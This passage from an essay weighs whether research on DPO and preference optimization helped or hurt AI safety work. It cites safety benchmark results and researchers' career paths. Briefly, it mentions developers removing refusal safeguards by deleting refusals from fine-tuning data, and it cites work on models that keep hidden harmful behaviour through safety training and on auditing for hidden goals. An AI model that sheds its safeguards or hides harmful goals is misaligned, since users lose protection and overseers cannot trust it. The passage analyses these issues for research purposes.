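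People could already remove safeguards without DPO, however. Lambert's slides mention "uncensored" models from April 2023, the month before the DPO paper. Their developers deleted refusals from the fine-tuning data, so the models didn't learn to refuse during fine-tuning. DPO gave such developers another option, but it's hard to say how much easier it made their work.

Safeguards can also weaken when nobody intends it. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tested 12 versions of Olmo 3 7B and found that DPO increased the share of unsafe answers in both the Instruct and the Think model. The table compares the base model, the model just before DPO and the finished model:

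| Model | SORRY-Bench, unsafe answers | AILuminate, unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct | 39.0% → 3.0% → 3.9% | 35.4% → 4.8% → 9.8% |
| Think | 39.0% → 8.9% → 7.6% | 35.4% → 13.8% → 15.3% |

The finished models were far safer than the base model, but on three of the four measures they were less safe than they had been just before DPO. The Allen Institute's own average over several safety tests rose slightly during DPO for both 7B models, so the conclusion depends on which tests are used. Outsiders could discover this disagreement only because the institute had released the intermediate models. Most developers do less to help safety researchers check their training.

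### Did the researchers move into safety?

Author lists provide a little evidence about whether the researchers moved into safety work. Nobody who wrote the original DPO paper, the SimPO paper or the likelihood displacement study is listed as an author on *AuditBench*, *Alignment Pretraining*, *Probe-Based Data Attribution* or *Open Character Training*. Some of them may still have gone into safety research, since four papers are a tiny part of the field. The lack of overlap does show that a method can be useful to safety researchers without its inventors joining them.

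*AuditBench*, for example, applied KTO without involving any of the five people who wrote the KTO paper. Six of its 11 authors listed an affiliation with the Anthropic Fellows Program or MATS, which both help people enter AI safety research. The other five were at Anthropic.

There are a few links between the two groups of researchers. Lambert, who led RewardBench, also co-wrote *Open Character Training* with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had led a well-known study of models that keep a hidden harmful behaviour through safety training. Danqi Chen worked on both SimPO and the study of failing refusals, and two authors of the original DPO paper went on to study overoptimization. These people applied their knowledge of preference optimization to questions that matter for safety. But none of these examples is a move from a university to a safety team, and there are too few of them to estimate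 how often such moves happen.

A researcher's later employer doesn't show whether they moved into safety work either, since Anthropic employs both people who make Claude better at programming and people who audit it for hidden goals. Arb Research's estimate that more than 500 people do iterative alignment "in some sense" mostly counts members of companies' post-training teams. DPO research looks like excellent preparation for safety work if those jobs count, but if only dedicated safety teams do, probably far fewer researchers made the move.

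A fair test would take a random sample of people who wrote preference optimization papers as students in 2023 and 2024 and record what they worked on a few years later. It would compare them with students from other areas of machine learning, because some people from every area move into safety. Programmes such as MATS could also report how many of their fellows had previously worked on preference optimization.

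Even a large difference between the groups would be hard to interpret. Some students may have chosen DPO because they already cared about safety and the papers called it "alignment". They might have gone into safety whatever they studied first. Experience with DPO plausibly made some of them better at safety work, because it teaches people to build datasets, run training jobs and notice when a model has learned the wrong thing. But students can learn most of these skills from other research on language models.

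### What else could the students have done?

How much a student's year on a new DPO loss takes away from safety research depends on what the student would have worked on otherwise. Lambert compares the excitement around DPO in 2024 to the later excitement around reinforcement learning and then tool use, which suggests that many people were following the most active topic in language-model research. Without DPO, they would probably have looked for some other way to improve chatbots, so their work on it probably took nothing away from safety research.

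Students who wanted to work on safety and took the word "alignment" at face value lost more, because they could have studied why models flatter users, how refusals fail or whether auditors can find hidden flaws. These topics require much the same skills, and some of the work was affordable. Razin and colleagues' study of refusals, for example, used models no larger than those in the SimPO paper. Xiao and Aranguri ranked all of OLMo 2's preference pairs in 36 hours on a single consumer graphics card for about $10, although repeating the training took more resources.

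A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how uncertain the net effect on safety research is. Suppose 100 students each spent two years on new loss functions, and 5 of them would otherwise have worked on safety. Safety research then lost 10 years of work. Suppose also that the experience led 2 of the other students into ten-year careers in safety. That added 20 years of work, for a net gain of 10. But if those two would have gone into safety anyway, the result is a net loss of 10 years. Small, plausible changes to the numbers can therefore reverse the answer.

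Counting years also doesn't measure what people accomplish. A reluctant safety researcher might contribute less than an enthusiastic engineer whose code others use. But if the choice of loss matters as little as Lambert thinks, spending two years on another variant was not very valuable, even for someone who only wanted better chatbots. Almost any careful study of preference data would probably have been more useful.

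Students could sometimes do both preference optimization and safety work. A group that had already trained ten models to compare their chat scores could also have run public tests of sycophancy and refusals on them, since training took most of the compute. The group would still have published its new loss, and readers would have learned whether the loss made the model safer.
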